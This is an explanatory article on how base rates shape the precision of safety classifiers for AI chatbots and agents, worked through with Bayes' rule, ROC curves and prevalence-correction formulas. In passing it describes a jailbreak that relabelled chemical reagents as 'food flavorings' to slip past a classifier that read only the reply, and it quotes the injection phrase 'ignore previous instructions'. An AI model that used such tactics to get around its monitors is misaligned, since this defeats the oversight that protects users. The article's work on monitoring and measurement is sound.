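# Base rates and the true cost of safety classifier errors in deployment

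## What does a safety classifier decide, and in what ways can it be wrong?

A safety classifier is an automated system that scores a message, a conversation or the record of an AI agent's actions for danger, and flags it when the score passes a threshold. AI developers run classifiers beside the main model, usually as smaller and cheaper models, because training the main model to decline dangerous requests doesn't stop all jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get past a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first such classifiers from the company, which develops the Claude models, cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% in tests.

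The harms range from help with biological weapons and cyberattacks to child sexual abuse material and signs that a user may hurt someone. Such messages are a tiny share of what people send to a chatbot. That share, called the prevalence or base rate, strongly affects how many of a classifier's alarms are real.

### What the classifier reads

The simplest classifier reads only the user's prompt. Anthropic's first system for blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), added a separate classifier that read only the model's reply. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how attackers exploited this separation by getting the model to call chemical reagents "food flavorings", so that the reply looked innocent to a classifier that couldn't see the prompt. The paper's fix is an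 exchange classifier, which scores the prompt alone, then keeps scoring as the model writes, reading the reply in batches of tokens (word fragments) together with the prompt.

The input can include a lot that the user didn't type. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the checks on Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, also cover memory, web search results and files. A web page that the model fetched can therefore trigger a block.

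An agent is a model that acts through tools, for instance by running commands on a computer, so its actions may be dangerous even when its text is not. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that checks a coding agent's riskier actions before they run. It reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's own explanations, because Anthropic did not want the agent to be able to persuade the classifier. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested detectors that score an agent's trace, the record of its tool calls, after the session is over, which is too late to stop a hijacked agent.

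Some dangers aren't visible in any single message. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes messages that look harmless individually but worrying as a pattern, within one long conversation or across several.

### From score to flag

A classifier gives each item x a numerical score f(x) and flags the item if f(x) ≥ θ, where θ is a threshold that people choose in different ways. Cunningham and colleagues ran their classifiers on WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and chose thresholds at which the system would refuse 0.1% of it. They fixed the number of flags and accepted whatever share of attacks the classifier then caught. Abbasi and colleagues instead chose the threshold that flags 80% of the attacks in their training data and accepted the resulting false alarms.

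The word "flag" covers different events. Anthropic's newer system is a cascade, in which a first stage that uses little compute passes suspicious items to a more accurate second stage. The first stage flags about 5.5% of traffic, but the whole system refuses only 0.05%. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial text-safety service, counts a message as flagged only if the service requests action on it, not if the service only logs it.

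### What may follow a flag

The most familiar response to a flag is refusal, where the system blocks the reply, sometimes partway through. Under fallback, the system sends the request to a less capable model instead. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that flagged biology questions to Fable 5 go to Opus 5. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the agent receives a denial and a reason when an action is flagged, then looks for another approach. After three denials in a row, or twenty in a session, a human takes over.

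Other responses affect the user's account. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists warnings, restrictions and termination, all of which users can appeal. Technopolis News' *OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings* (2026) reports 24-hour suspensions for users who seek material that sexualizes children. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) describes plans to let ChatGPT end conversations that fixate on violence, and to pause the account if this keeps happening.

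A flag can also go to a person. At OpenAI, trained staff read the flagged activity in context and may dismiss the flag, ban the user or escalate the case. If they see an imminent and credible risk to others, the company notifies the police. OpenAI made more than 200 law enforcement referrals in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). It reports child sexual abuse material far more often. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 such reports for the first half of 2026, all sent to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a US clearinghouse.

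Flagging an account and choosing how to respond are separate decisions, and either can be wrong even if the other is right. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI's misuse scans had flagged the suspect's account, and that the company banned it without telling the police. A more sensitive classifier would have made no difference, because the scans had already flagged the account.

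### The four outcomes

An item is either harmful or not, and the classifier either flags it or does not, so there are four possible outcomes. *Beyond Simulations* (2026), an audit of a mental-health chatbot, has a small but complete example from real use. A language model judge checked 600 sessions for signs of suicidal thinking or self-harm, and clinicians labelled the same sessions blind. The "harmful" class here consists of people at risk rather than wrongdoers, but the outcomes are counted the same way.

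| | Truly harmful | Truly harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 6 (true alarms) | 5 (false alarms) | 11 |
| Not flagged | 0 (misses) | 589 (correct passes) | 589 |
| Total | 6 | 594 | 600 |

Every basic measure is one of these numbers divided by another.

| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence (base rate) | Harmful items ÷ all items | 6 ÷ 600 = 1% |
| Detection rate (sensitivity, recall, true-positive rate) | Flagged harmful items ÷ all harmful items | 6 ÷ 6 = 100% |
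| False-positive rate (one minus specificity) | Flagged harmless items ÷ all harmless items | 5 ÷ 594 = 0.84% |
| Precision (positive predictive value) | Flagged harmful items ÷ all flagged items | 6 ÷ 11 = 54.5% |
| Flag rate | All flagged items ÷ all items | 11 ÷ 600 = 1.8% |

The share of harmful items that the classifier misses is one minus the detection rate. It is zero here, but with only six cases, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from 54% to 100%.

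The judge wrongly flags five of the 594 harmless sessions, a false-positive rate below 1%, but those five make up nearly half of its 11 alarms. The detection rate and the false-positive rate each use only one column of the first table, so adding more harmless traffic of the same sort changes neither. Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, uses both columns of the top row, so it changes with prevalence, and Bayes' rule gives the exact relationship.

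Flag rates are sometimes reported as false-positive rates. Cunningham and colleagues define their 0.05% as the proportion of queries that the system refused, which is a flag rate. Anthropic's summary of the same work calls it a refusal rate "on harmless queries", which would be a false-positive rate. Because false alarms are a subset of all alarms, the false-positive rate can be no higher than the flag rate divided by the harmless share of traffic. When misuse is very rare, that limit is still about 0.05%. The false-positive rate could be much lower if many of the refused queries were harmful, but the flag rate alone doesn't show how many were.

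Deciding which items belong in each column is a harder problem. The difficult cases are hard negatives, which are harmless items that closely resemble harmful ones, such as a vaccine researcher's question about a pathogen. Anthropic's post on its biology safeguards defines a false positive as a classifier firing on content outside its intended scope. Professional virology is inside that scope, so under this definition, blocking the researcher's question is a correct alarm. But elsewhere the same post calls blocked questions from legitimate biologists false positives, which would make the block an error. Anthropic also deliberately sets its classifiers to catch some requests it knows are probably benign, a band that *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls a "safety margin". A false-positive rate means little unless the reader knows whether blocks in this margin count as false positives.

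The text of an agent's action may not be enough to determine the correct label. Deleting a remote branch, for example, can be routine or destructive depending on what the user agreed to. Anthropic examined the dangerous actions that its coding classifier let through, and in most of them the classifier had correctly identified the danger but mistook something the user had said for permission.

### Moving the threshold

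Lowering the threshold θ catches more harmful items but also flags more harmless ones, and raising it does the reverse. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026) shows this on a single detector. In its experiments, one AI agent presses another to reveal a secret, such as a deploy token. The detector reads the second agent's internal activations just before each call to the model and tries to flag calls that will leak the secret. At a lower threshold, it caught 82% of leaking calls and flagged 5.5% of calls in episodes where the agent never gave in. At a higher threshold, it flagged 0.1% of those harmless calls but caught 21% of leaking ones.

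Each such pair of detection rate and false-positive rate is an operating point. Plotting detection rate against false-positive rate for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which runs from the point where the classifier flags nothing to the point where it flags everything. The area under the curve (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect ranking. Raghav's detector had an AUROC of 0.98 in comparisons limited to calls from the same scenario and round of conversation.

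That AUROC of 0.98 is the same whether a developer picks the threshold that catches 82% of leaks or the one that catches 21%. The AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that no developer would use. Suppose a classifier catches nothing until its false-positive rate reaches 0.1%, and everything from there on. Its AUROC is 0.999, but it is useless to a developer who can tolerate a rate of only 0.05%. The ROC curve also doesn't depend on prevalence, as Abbasi and colleagues point out. This makes it easy to carry from one dataset to another, but it means the curve can't show how many alarms will be real.

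The curve helps to distinguish a moved threshold from a better classifier. Anthropic's check on coding agents has a fast first stage that wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding a slower second stage, which reasons about the actions the first has flagged, cut wrongful blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. This was mostly a trade of more misses for fewer wrongful blocks, though a favourable one, and the 17% is based on only 52 dangerous actions. By contrast, Technopolis News reports that in early tests OpenAI's new classifier for child abuse images flagged 48% fewer images while catching the same number of abusive ones. Its precision was therefore about 1.9 times higher, with no loss of detection. Moving the old classifier's threshold could have achieved this only if none of the images it stopped flagging were abusive.

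### The unit of count

All these rates are shares of something, and the something may be a message, an exchange, an agent's action, a whole session or an account. The 0.05% of Cunningham and colleagues is per query. Take a session of 50 exchanges, and suppose that each has a 0.05% chance of a flag, independently of the others. The chance of at least one flag in the session is

1 − (1 − 0.0005)^50 ≈ 2.5%,

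or about one session in forty. Whether a user would call the filter unobtrusive may depend on which of the two figures matches how they work.

Independence is close to the worst case. If the same few sessions drew all the flags, with every exchange flagged, the share of affected sessions would be as low as 0.05%. Real traffic falls in between, as Raghav found for one detector. The median harmless episode had 23 scored calls, so a 5% flag rate per call should have affected 69% of episodes if flags were independent, but it affected 59% because flags cluster. Reviewers would see only 5% of calls if each flag sent one call to review, but if a flag halts the agent, the detector would stop most of the harmless episodes, which is why Raghav also needed the strict threshold.

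*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) defines false-alarm risk as the probability that a monitor raises an alarm at any step of a sequence that is in fact safe. Longer sequences give the monitor more chances to raise a false alarm. The any-step rule also makes detection look better. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, test on recorded jailbreaks and count an attack as stopped if the classifier flags it at any point in the reply.

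Two figures for Anthropic's coding agent show how much a rate can depend on whether it is counted per action or per session. The first account of the system gives a false-positive rate of 0.4% per action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto include a denial. The two figures could reflect much the same behaviour, because at 0.4% per action, with independent errors, a session with about 26 checked actions has a 10% chance of at least one false positive. The gap could also have other causes, since Gusto's figure includes correct denials and comes from another company and a later period.

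Report totals also need careful reading, because OpenAI may file several reports about the same user or the same piece of content, as it explains in its child safety report for the first half of 2025. The 126,597 reports from early 2026 therefore concern an unknown, and presumably smaller, number of people.

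## Why are most alarms false when attacks are rare?

Suppose a classifier catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless exchanges. If it reads a million exchanges, 100 of which are attacks, it flags 95 of the attacks and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless exchanges. Only 95 of its 10,094 alarms are real, so its precision is 0.94%.

Harmless exchanges outnumber attacks by 9,999 to 1. A classifier that catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless exchanges therefore raises about a hundred false alarms for every real one. Lowering the false-positive rate helps, but it has to fall more than a hundredfold before most alarms are real.

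| False-positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.94% |
| 0.38% | 95 | about 3,800 | 2.4% |
| 0.05% | 95 | about 500 | 16% |
| 0.0095% | 95 | 95 | 50% |
| 0.001% | 95 | about 10 | 90% |

A false-positive rate of 0.05% is low, equal to the share of all queries that Cunningham and colleagues' system refused. Even so, about five in six alarms would be false. Precision reaches 50% when true and false alarms are equal in number, which here requires a false-positive rate of 0.0095%, just under the prevalence of 0.01%. For any rare attack, the false-positive rate needed for 50% precision is roughly the prevalence multiplied by the detection rate.

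The figure of 100 attacks per million exchanges is an assumption. Real prevalence depends on the type of harm and is hard to measure, and precision is very sensitive to it. At a false-positive rate of 0.05%, precision would be 1.9% with 10 attacks per million exchanges and 66% with 1,000.

### Bayes' rule

The same calculation works for any traffic. Write π for the prevalence, D for the detection rate and F for the false-positive rate. True alarms are a share πD of all traffic and false alarms are a share (1 − π)F, so

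precision = πD / (πD + (1 − π)F).

This is Bayes' rule, which converts the chance of a flag given an attack into the chance of an attack given a flag. In the first row of the table, those chances are 95% and 0.94%, respectively.

Comparing true alarms with false alarms, instead of with all alarms, gives a simpler version in terms of odds:

precision / (1 − precision) = π / (1 − π) × D / F.

π / (1 − π) is the prior odds that an exchange is an attack, before the classifier has scored it. D / F is the likelihood ratio, the factor by which a flag multiplies those odds. In the example, the prior odds are 1 to 9,999. A false-positive rate of 1% gives a likelihood ratio of 95, so the odds that a flagged exchange is an attack are about 1 to 105. At 0.38%, the likelihood ratio is 250 and the odds are 1 to 40. At 0.05%, it is 1,900 and the odds are about 1 to 5.

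The odds form of Bayes' rule shows how much each improvement helps. Raising detection from 95% to 100% multiplies the odds that an alarm is real by only 1.05, while halving the false-positive rate doubles them. A developer who wants higher precision should therefore work mostly on reducing false alarms, although precision may not be the right goal.

A second classifier can raise the odds that a flagged exchange is an attack. Suppose those odds are 1 to 105 after the first flag, and the second classifier also has a likelihood ratio of 95. If it flags the exchange too, the odds rise to about 0.9 to 1, a probability of 47%. This assumes the two classifiers make independent mistakes. If both tend to misjudge the same vaccine questions, the second flag adds much less.

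By Bayes' rule, precision equals the detection rate times the prevalence, divided by the flag rate. Since the detection rate can't exceed 100%, precision can't exceed the prevalence divided by the flag rate. If 0.01% of traffic is attacks and a system flags 0.05% of traffic, its precision is at most 20%, however good its classifier is. An outsider with a rough estimate of prevalence can apply this limit to a published refusal rate without knowing the false-positive rate.

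Bayes' rule also explains how a classifier can do very well in a test and badly in use. The classifier with 95% detection and a 1% false-positive rate has a precision of 99% on a test set that is half attacks, but only 0.94% on the million exchanges with the same threshold.

Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, measured a drop of this kind in financial data. Their detector looks for sudden moves in stock-index futures in order to build a list of major economic announcements, and official records show which detections are real. They ran it on three sets of dates:

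| Dates searched | Share with a real announcement | Share of detections that were false |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve meetings | 100% | 0% |
| First Fridays of the month (jobs reports) | 82% | 9% |
| Business days 6–16 of the month (inflation figures) | about 10% | 81.7% |

Averaging the precision on the first two sets would have predicted 95.5% on the third. The actual precision was 18.3%, close to the 17.7% predicted using Bayes' rule. The Federal Reserve dates couldn't reveal the problem because a test with no harmless items can't produce a false alarm. By the paper's calculation, the detector accepts about 36% of periods with no announcement.

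The prediction was so close partly because it used the detection rate from each set of dates, which was 90% for Federal Reserve meetings and about two thirds for the others. A safety classifier's detection and false-positive rates can likewise change with the kind of attacks or harmless items.

### Hackers and spies

Computer security researchers faced this problem long before chatbots. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small site with a couple of dozen users that logs a million audit records a day. He assumed two attempted intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, so 2 in every 100,000 records came from an attack. A single security officer, probably with other duties, would respond to the alarms.

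With perfect detection and a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, about two thirds of alarms would be real. Lowering detection to a more realistic 70% would reduce that share only to 58%. But raising the false-positive rate to 1 in 1,000 would reduce it to about 2%, even with perfect detection. Axelsson concluded that false alarms, rather than missed intrusions, limited intrusion detection systems.

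In the 2% case, the officer would face about 100 false alarms a day alongside two real ones, because Axelsson groups the records into events of ten, which makes 100,000 events a day. That number of alarms is not overwhelming, but he worried that the officer would learn to ignore them all. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, the journal version from 2000, he cites research on operators of power stations, paper mills and ships, and infers that most people would lose faith in an alarm that is wrong half the time. He knew of no such experiments on intrusion detection, so his demand for a precision above one half is based on an analogy with those operators.

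In the journal version, Axelsson also compares this requirement with published tests of real detectors, using the most favorable result wherever a test gave a range. Several detectors had false-positive rates 10 to 1,000 times too high, so at his assumed prevalence, between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000 of their alarms would have been real. The best detector in an evaluation for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, came close to the requirement. But Axelsson suspected that the evaluation had used similar harmless traffic for training and testing, which would have made false alarms look rarer than they would be in practice. He thought no one had yet shown whether detectors could meet the requirement.

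The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) applied the same arithmetic to lie-detector tests for government employees. Its example had 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, and a polygraph with an area under the ROC curve of 0.90, which is more accurate than the evidence supported.

| Threshold | Spies who fail the test | Loyal employees who fail | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
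| Sensitive | 8 of 10 | 1,598 of 9,990 | 0.5% |
| Strict | 2 of 10 | 39 of 9,990 | 4.9% |

The strict threshold makes precision about ten times higher but lets six more spies pass. It also classifies over 99.5% of the employees correctly, but that isn't evidence that the test works. An agency that passed everyone without testing them would classify about 99.9% of employees correctly and catch no spies.

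The National Research Council then considered the same polygraph for 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty. Depending on the threshold, 83% to 98% of the suspects who failed would be guilty. At the sensitive threshold, the test produces about 200 false alarms for each spy caught among the employees, but only about 0.2 for each guilty suspect caught. This thousandfold difference comes entirely from the prior odds, which are 1 to 999 for the employees and 1 to 1 for the suspects. The council found that the base rate mattered more than the test's accuracy or the threshold.

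The share of flags that are correct depends on the prevalence of attacks in the group a flagged item comes from, which may differ from the prevalence in all traffic. Suppose 1% of the exchanges from a group of accounts are attacks. If a classifier has 95% detection and a false-positive rate of 0.05%, about 95% of its flags on those exchanges would be correct. This figure holds only if the false-positive rate is as low for those accounts as for everyone else, and for a group of virologists it might be much higher.

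### How doctors and students misread the figures

In 1978, Casscells and colleagues asked physicians how likely it is that someone who tests positive has a disease, if the disease affects 1 person in 1,000 and the test has a false-positive rate of 5%. *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving* (Johnson and Tubau, 2015) reports that 18% of the physicians gave the right answer, 2%, while 45% answered 95%, which is the share of healthy people the test correctly clears. The question leaves out the detection rate, but even a test that detected every case would find one sick person in 1,000 and wrongly flag about 50 healthy ones.

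Doctors did not do much better decades later. In a 2014 study, Harvard and MIT researchers put a question of this kind to 61 doctors and medical students, and most got it wrong, according to WGBH's *Doctors' Muddled Statistical Knowledge May Harm Patients* (2015). *Medicine's Uncomfortable Relationship With Math* (Greenspun, 2015) reports that 14 people gave the correct answer of 2% and 27 said 95%.

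In *Probabilistic reasoning in clinical medicine*, Eddy (1982) studied how physicians interpret mammograms. In his problem, 1% of women have breast cancer, the test detects 80% of cancers, and 9.6% of healthy women also test positive. A woman who tests positive has a 7.8% chance of having cancer. But according to Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, 95 out of 100 physicians put the chance between 70% and 80%, which is close to the detection rate.

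Gigerenzer and Hoffrage thought that the percentages were a large part of the difficulty, and restated the problem in counts. Out of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer. Of those 10, 8 test positive, as do 95 of the 990 women without cancer. So 103 women test positive, and 8 of them have cancer. Such counts, which psychologists call natural frequencies, make the calculation easier because the 8 and the 95 already include the base rate, so nobody has to multiply by it.

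In their experiment, 60 students at the University of Salzburg, none of whom knew Bayes' theorem, solved 15 problems in different formats. An answer counted as correct only if the number was right and the student's written working showed a valid method. Students got 16% of answers correct when the problems used percentages and 46% when they used counts. In a shorter version that needed fewer steps, the figures were 28% and 50%.

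Only some of the students' mistakes came from ignoring the base rate. The most common mistake was to multiply the base rate by the detection rate and stop there, sometimes with a small adjustment. About 21% of all answers did this, while about 9% gave the detection rate itself or a slight adjustment of it. The product of the two rates is too low because it leaves out the false alarms. In the million-exchange example, it would be 0.0095%, about a hundredth of the true precision at a 1% false-positive rate.

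Later research confirmed that counts help, but most people still fail to solve the problems. *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?* (McDowell and Jacobs, 2016) analysed 90 effects from 30 papers. *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) reports that, on average, 4% of participants in that meta-analysis solved the problems when given probabilities and 24% when given counts. Weber and colleagues found that many people who receive counts convert them back into probabilities and then struggle with the harder calculation. They suspect that school teaches this habit.

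The benefit of counts also depends on the reader and the presentation. Chapman and Liu (2009), in *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*, gave questionnaires to 342 college students and found that counts helped mainly those who were good with numbers. In *Natural frequency trees improve diagnostic efficiency in Bayesian reasoning*, participants solved 6% of problems with probabilities in plain text, 42% with counts in plain text, and 60% with counts in a tree diagram.

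All these experiments gave people the numbers they needed. Someone who knows only a safety classifier's detection rate and false-positive rate can't work out its precision, whatever format the rates are in, because precision also depends on the prevalence of attacks.

### What low precision does not show

A filter can be useful even if most of its alarms are false. With a false-positive rate of 0.05%, reviewers who read the 595 flagged exchanges would find 95 of the 100 attacks. If they read 595 random exchanges, they would have about a 6% chance of finding even one. A flagged exchange has a 16% chance of being an attack, compared with 0.01% for a random exchange, a factor of about 1,600. Even at a false-positive rate of 1%, a flagged exchange is 94 times as likely to be an attack as a random one.

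Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* describes how police used face recognition to scan about 170,000 fans for people of interest at a 2017 football final in Cardiff. The software flagged 2,470 people, 2,297 of them wrongly. Its precision was 7%, but it narrowed the crowd to a list that contained 173 correct matches. Whether the scan was worthwhile depends on the value of finding those 173 people and on what the police did to the other 2,297. The article notes that most fire alarms are false too, and that people accept them because the inconvenience is small compared with the lives they save.

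The National Research Council reached a similar view of the polygraph. Doctors sometimes screen for rare conditions with imperfect tests because they can follow a positive result with a more accurate test. The polygraph has no such follow-up test, so the council advised agencies that insist on using it to treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate, never as grounds for action against an employee. A safety classifier with 16% precision might likewise be good enough for choosing which exchanges get a second check, but a poor basis for banning users. The lowest acceptable precision depends on how much harm false alarms and misses cause.

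Because attacks are rare, an unflagged exchange is also very likely to be harmless, even if the classifier is poor. With a false-positive rate of 1%, the example classifier passes 989,906 exchanges, of which five are attacks, so an unflagged exchange has a 99.9995% probability of being harmless. That probability would be 99.995% if the classifier missed half of the attacks, and 99.99% with no classifier. Axelsson calls this the base-rate fallacy in reverse.

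In the polygraph example with the strict threshold, 99.9% of the employees who pass are loyal, yet eight of the ten spies also pass. The council warned that trusting the test too much could lead agencies to relax their other security measures. A developer could make the same mistake by trusting a filter because nearly everything it lets through is harmless, which would be true of almost any filter when attacks are rare.

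## How rare is misuse in real traffic, and how can it be measured?

No AI developer appears to have published the share of its traffic that consists of jailbreaks, or of requests for help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Outsiders who want to estimate a filter's precision have to guess the prevalence of attacks or borrow a figure from a related problem. The available figures cover users in distress, harmful replies from the model, and web pages with instructions aimed at AI agents.

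### What the published figures count

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) provides the best-known estimates, but they concern people who may need help, not malicious users.

| Possible sign | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicide | 0.15% (explicit signs of planning or intent) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent) |
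| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The shares of users are three to seven times the shares of messages, because one such message in a week is enough for a user to be counted, however many ordinary ones they send. For suicide, the gap would be wider if the users' column also included implicit signs. The message share is the right base rate for a classifier that scores single messages. Using 0.07% instead of 0.01% in Bayes' rule would overstate the odds that a flag is correct by a factor of seven. But counting single messages misses risks that emerge only across separate conversations, such as those that OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes.

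OpenAI calls its percentages initial estimates and warns that small differences in measurement can change them a lot because the conversations are so rare. In a footnote, it compares the problem to testing for a rare disease and accepts that a detector with useful recall will produce some false positives. OpenAI doesn't say in the post how many false positives remain in the percentages. If no messages showed real signs of psychosis or mania, a detector that wrongly flagged 0.01% of ordinary messages would still give a rate of 0.01%.

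One way to estimate misuse is to count harmful replies. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used a language model to grade replies from real ChatGPT conversations. Out of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, 15.9 broke OpenAI's rules on violent wrongdoing, 12.3 broke its rules on sexual content involving minors, and 4.6 broke its rules on extremism. These figures leave out requests that the model refused, so harmful requests are probably more common than harmful replies. The sample also excludes temporary chats, business customers, conversations with attached files, and users who don't let OpenAI train on their data, so it may well miss careful attackers.

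In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses for prompt injections, which are instructions planted in content that an AI system will read. They looked for nearly 4,000 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". Of 27,860 matches, 12,075 were real injections, and many of the rest were in tutorials, source code or news articles about the attack. The real injections were on 9,676 pages, or about 8 pages per million. The search would have missed injections with other wordings.

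An agent's chance of encountering an injection could be much higher or lower than 8 in a million, because the search counted each page once and agents visit some pages far more often than others. Pinterest handles this problem by defining prevalence as the share of views that went to violating content, as described in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026). The paper does not report the levels for sensitive policies, which are confidential.

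Counts of banned accounts don't measure how common misuse is. Anthropic reported 11.4 million bans for the first half of 2026 (*System Trust and Reporting*, 2026), up from 1.45 million for the previous half-year. The company also bans accounts for breaking its terms of service or its rules on supported regions, and the report doesn't give the total number of accounts. The eightfold rise could come from more misuse, better detection or stricter enforcement of the regional rules. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2023) makes a similar point about social media, where a rise in takedowns may reflect more hate speech, more moderation or a new policy.

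Outside researchers have little data on real traffic. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) consider tests on providers' own traffic infeasible because of privacy restrictions, so for *JailbreaksOverTime* they assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries from public sources. The proportion of jailbreaks results from how they built the collection, so it doesn't measure how often people attempt jailbreaks.

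In a 2026 pilot, Anthropic gave groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR (a non-profit that evaluates AI models) summaries of about 250,000 conversations each. Claude read the conversations and described clusters of similar ones. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that these descriptions sometimes "assume the worst" and can't support strong claims about how common a harm is. Rare misuse might not appear at all, because the system drops or merges clusters that are too small. At a prevalence of 0.01%, 250,000 conversations would include about 25 cases of misuse.

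### From flags to prevalence

Developers publish some flag rates, but a flag rate counts false alarms and leaves out misses. The first stage of Anthropic's classifier cascade and the cascade as a whole have flag rates that differ by a factor of 110, even though the share of attacks in the traffic is the same for both.

A developer who knows a classifier's error rates can work backwards from its flags. If q is the flag rate, π the prevalence, D the detection rate and F the false-positive rate, then

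q = πD + (1 − π)F,

and solving for π gives

π = (q − F) / (D − F).

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it the same way for language models that grade text. Subtracting F removes the false alarms, and dividing by D − F makes up for the misses.

Take a flag rate of 0.05% and a detection rate of 95%. The answer depends almost entirely on the false-positive rate:

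| Assumed false-positive rate | Estimated prevalence | Implied precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.04% | about 0.01% | about 20% |
| 0.03% | about 0.02% | about 40% |

Lowering the assumed false-positive rate by 0.01 percentage points can raise the estimate from no attacks to about 100 per million exchanges. If the assumed rate is higher than the flag rate, the formula gives a negative prevalence. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which applies the correction to a language model that compares reviews of scientific papers, sets such results to zero. A zero produced this way means only that false alarms could account for all the flags.

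*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the correction also becomes unstable when D and F are close. For a poor detector with D = 10% and F = 5%, an error of one percentage point in the flag rate changes the estimated prevalence by 20 points.

Measuring F precisely enough is expensive. To pin down a false-positive rate near 0.035% to within 0.005 percentage points, with 95% confidence, a developer would need about 540,000 exchanges known to be harmless. It is much cheaper to review the flags. If a share P of them are real, then true alarms make up qP of all traffic, and

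π = qP / D.

Suppose reviewers read 600 flagged exchanges and find that 120 are attacks. Precision is then 20%, give or take about 3 points. If the classifier flags 0.05% of exchanges and detects 95% of attacks, prevalence is about 0.01%. This estimate requires the detection rate but not the false-positive rate. If the classifier actually detects 20% of attacks, the same review results imply a prevalence of 0.05%.

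When a filter flags almost nothing, misuse may be rare or the filter may be missing most of it. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a language model that checks the work of AI agents handling transactions, and finds that it catches roughly a fifth of the kinds of defect it should. By the paper's rough calculation, if such a checker flags 10% of items, the true share with defects is between 29% and 56%. In one case the checker flagged nothing, and no correction can recover the true share from that result.

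### Verification bias

A developer can't measure a classifier's detection rate by reviewing only the exchanges it flags, because the attacks it misses are not among them. Suppose a classifier catches half of all attacks and has a false-positive rate of 0.05%. In a million exchanges with 100 attacks, it flags 50 attacks and about 500 harmless exchanges, and misses the other 50 attacks. Reviewers who read only the roughly 550 flagged exchanges see none of the missed attacks, so the detection rate looks to them like 100%.

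Medical researchers call this verification bias. It arises when doctors order a definitive test mainly for patients whose first test was positive, so few of the sick patients whose first test was negative are identified.

Reading a sample of unflagged exchanges helps, but the calculation has to account for those left unread. Suppose the reviewers also read a random tenth of the unflagged exchanges, about 100,000 of them, and find five attacks. If they pool everything they have read, they get a detection rate of 50 out of 55, or 91%, which is too high. The pooled false-positive rate is also too high, at about 0.5%, or ten times the true figure, because the pool contains every false alarm but only a tenth of the harmless exchanges that were not flagged.

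The standard remedy in medical statistics is the Begg–Greenes correction, which scales each group back up to its full size. If M is the share of reviewed unflagged exchanges that are attacks, then

D = qP / (qP + (1 − q)M).

Here the five attacks represent 50, so the detection rate is 50 out of 100. The denominator of the formula is the prevalence, so the same review measures both prevalence and the detection rate.

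The correction assumes that reviewers choose unflagged exchanges without regard to whether they are attacks. Exchanges found through a user complaint or a police inquiry violate this assumption because they are more likely than average to be harmful. If the developer scaled up these exchanges as though they were a random sample, it would greatly overstate the number of misses.

The reviewers would have read about 100,000 exchanges to find five attacks, which are too few for a precise estimate even if the sample is random. By chance alone, the true number of misses could plausibly be anywhere from 16 to 117, which puts the detection rate between 30% and 76%.

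### Sampling the unflagged traffic

How many exchanges reviewers must label depends on how rare attacks are. For a simple random sample and a rare class, the number needed for a 95% margin of error of r, as a fraction of the prevalence, is about

n = 3.84 / (πr²).

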